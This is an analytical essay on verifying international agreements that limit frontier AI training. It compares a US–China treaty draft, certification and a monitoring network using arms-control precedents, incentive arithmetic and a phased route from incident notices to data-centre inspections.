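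The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for inspecting private companies. Its inspectors visit chemical plants routinely, so a visit does not imply an accusation. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but none is known to have done so since the convention took effect in 1997. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think states hesitate to accuse a violator that has a powerful protector. In their design, unusual readings would trigger an inspection automatically.

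The US–China draft makes this problem worse. It requires both countries to agree before a challenge inspection takes place and makes no exception when the suspected site belongs to one of them, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Both would have continuous access to declared data centres, but challenge inspections are mainly for finding undeclared ones.

Governments seem to prefer that international bodies carry out challenge inspections. Chennery and colleagues found that treaties put these bodies in charge of nine of 13 mechanisms for such inspections, but only 21 percent of all the mechanisms they studied.

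Automatic triggers have a different weakness, which is that most alarms can be false. Suppose a network monitors 1,000 data centres, two of which are breaking the agreement, and it flags 90 percent of violating sites and 2 percent of compliant ones. On average it would flag about 22 data centres, and only about one alarm in 12 would be genuine. Each false alarm would still let inspectors into a compliant site, and a government would be unlikely to accept that at an intelligence agency's data centre.

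The network would also struggle to hire inspectors. International nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior frontier AI engineers earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### What 128 agreements suggest

A team at an AI safety hackathon looked for broader patterns in the Alva Myrdal Centre's database by coding 128 arms-control agreements for access (the authority to see and inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the amount of reporting and compliance required).

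Most agreements relied on talks and declarations rather than strong inspections. Agreements that allowed more access usually imposed heavier burdens, but did not offer correspondingly more recourse. Agreements between two states had more inspection and heavier duties, while larger agreements gave members more chances to consult but weaker powers to inspect. If a global AI agency followed this pattern, most of its members could complain about a rival's data centre but could not inspect it.

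These results are very preliminary. One team member did the coding, which records what an agreement contains but not which states bear the burden. The NPT looks fairly mild by this measure, although its duties are very unequal. The pattern also does not show that better ways to appeal would make states more willing to accept inspections.

### Rewards and penalties

A state has a reason to cheat if:

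gain from cheating > chance of detection × penalty

If a secret training run is worth 100 points to a state and inspectors would detect it half the time, the state gains on average by cheating unless the penalty exceeds 200 points. A very large penalty could deter cheating, but it could also discourage states that intend to obey from joining, because inspectors might wrongly accuse them.

Suppose also that an honest member has a 3 percent chance of wrongful punishment, and that membership is otherwise worth 10 points. An honest state would then refuse to join if the penalty exceeded 333 points, because 3 percent of 333 is about 10. The penalty needed to deter cheating also rises slightly, because a state that obeys the rules may still be punished.

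| Chance of detection | Smallest penalty that deters cheating | Largest penalty an honest state would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 588 | 333 |
| 40% | 270 | 333 |
| 60% | 175 | 333 |

If the chance of detecting cheating is 20 percent, no penalty both deters cheating and attracts honest members. Either of two changes would fix this without better detection. Halving the rate of wrongful punishment raises the largest acceptable penalty to 667 and lowers the smallest one that deters cheating to 541. Doubling the value of membership also raises the largest acceptable penalty to 667, which is enough to deter cheating. The example leaves out what inspectors might learn, the central problem in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

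Access to chips is a good reward for countries that import them. Withholding it is also a convenient penalty for the other members to impose, because AI chips age quickly and a state cannot rely on a stockpile for long. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would have strong reasons to comply. China would have weaker ones, since it is already replacing foreign chips with domestic ones. The penalty would hardly work against the United States, which designs most advanced AI chips.

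The US–China draft allows much harsher responses. After trying diplomacy and sanctions, a member could sabotage or bomb a facility trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that never joined the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They argue that stating the threat openly would deter violations and let the treaty restrict the use of force.

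Such a threat is hardly credible between nuclear powers. If either China or the United States cheated, the other would probably respond by resuming training. The threat would mainly affect weaker countries, which might see it as a reason to oppose the treaty.

The rules for leaving also affect who joins. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons may be the closest precedent. START ran for 15 years and could be extended five years at a time. A party could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events jeopardised its supreme interests.

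The US–China draft uses the same wording but has no end date and requires 12 months' notice. During that year, the departing state would have to surrender or disable all its registered clusters. This would stop a state from using the treaty as cover while it prepared to race. But a president would have to agree to give up most of the country's AI computing capacity if it ever left the treaty. A limit that expired after a few years unless both sides renewed it would be much easier to sign.

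### Lost benefits and concentrated power

A strict cap would prevent useful models as well as dangerous ones, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback, but argue that people could keep using existing models and that the technical body could exempt work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even when it exceeds the cap.

That is a good answer to the fear of losing today's AI, but it does not make up for whatever future general-purpose models might have achieved. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how great the danger is. The draft's case rests on the claim that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A government that put the chance at one in 10,000 would see mainly the lost benefits. Certification gives up less, because it delays or blocks a training run only when a regulator finds the risk too high.

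Another objection is that a monitoring body could gain too much power. Under the US–China draft, officials would know where nearly all large groups of AI chips were and would follow the careers of many researchers. They might also be able to switch chips off remotely.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present race is more dangerous in this respect, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow legal powers, shared control and publicity as safeguards. This comparison will persuade only people who expect superintelligence fairly soon. It also does not excuse the draft's weaknesses. The United States and China would judge complaints about each other, and either could veto a finding. An independent appeals panel would help, though both governments would probably resist it.

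### How the designs fare against governments' objections

- The United States rejects control by international bodies and does not want to fall behind China. The US–China draft avoids a UN body and gives Washington a veto, but Scher and colleagues concede that it gives up the American lead. Certification would preserve the lead but let foreigners judge American regulation. The United States has no federal law on frontier training, so a strict agency might refuse to certify it. The monitoring network would need the kind of new body that Washington does not want the G20 to set up.
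- China has objected to closed and exclusive groups, which counts heavily against certification by American allies. Belfield notes that his pact would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips. The US–China draft would give Beijing equal status, but a freeze might leave its models slightly behind. The network best fits Xi's call for shared rules, at least until an automatic alarm sends inspectors to a Chinese site.
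- India argues that governance must not freeze the gap in capabilities. A cap below the compute for EKA-1 would do so almost literally. Certification would let India keep training larger models.
- Japan wants states to be free to monitor models in different ways. Certification suits this best, especially in the version that Trager and others proposed in 2023. Belfield explains that their organisation would judge whole jurisdictions, while his own agency would also check companies and data centres. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) gives aviation, shipping and money laundering as fields where international bodies already check whether countries adopt good rules.
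- Britain complained in 2025 of a lack of practical clarity and too little attention to national security. The US–China draft is the clearest of the three, but Britain would have no seat on its council at first. Certification would make better use of Britain's experience in testing.
- The signatories of the September Call want an institution that does not widen the gap in access to AI. The network and the certifying agency would both be institutions, but refusing chips to uncertified countries could widen that gap.

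None of the designs answers both American and Chinese objections. The two governments would more plausibly accept a reciprocal agreement with a high threshold, no new global body and an expiry date. It would give each government its first reliable information about the other's largest training runs, but it would not achieve the US–China draft's aim of preventing superintelligence. Other countries could meanwhile develop certification among themselves.

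### From incident notices to inspections

Scher and colleagues describe one possible route to their treaty, starting with joint declarations and exchanges of information. Washington and Beijing could adapt its early stages without committing themselves to the final one:

1. Incident notices. They define an AI incident and set a deadline for reporting it through the channel they are already developing.
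2. Notice of training runs. Each tells the other before starting a run above, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. Once a year it also describes its most consequential systems in confidence, without revealing weights or algorithms.
3. Declarations of data centres. They begin with sites of more than 100,000 H100s, which satellites can usually find, so each can check the other's list from outside.
4. Trial inspections. Each admits the same number of foreign inspectors to one commercial data centre whose owner agrees. Government hackers from both countries try to defeat the equipment beforehand.
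5. A limit with routine inspections. It starts high, covers only sites that inspectors can check, and expires unless both sides renew it.

The 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests left out underground tests because they were hard to detect. An AI agreement could also leave out small data centres at first. Scher and colleagues consider registering the largest sites within ten days and those above 10,000 H100s within the following 30 days. They warn that a gradual approach gives states more time to hide chips. Hidden chips matter less while the limit on training runs is high, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about ten months even on 10,000 hidden H100s.

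American allies could take a parallel route that Belfield sets out. Their testing institutes would first evaluate models together, then agree on common standards, and later let an agency check compliance remotely and audit data centres. The chip suppliers would give each advanced chip an identity number, record every sale and carry out random audits. They would make sales conditional on certification only after taking these steps.

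Both routes could easily stall before inspections begin. Incident notices and declarations require little of governments, which could point to them as progress for years. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, but its members did not agree on a model for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s. Governments could reduce the delay by arranging the trial inspections now, since inspectors can practise at one willing company's data centre before governments agree on a limit.
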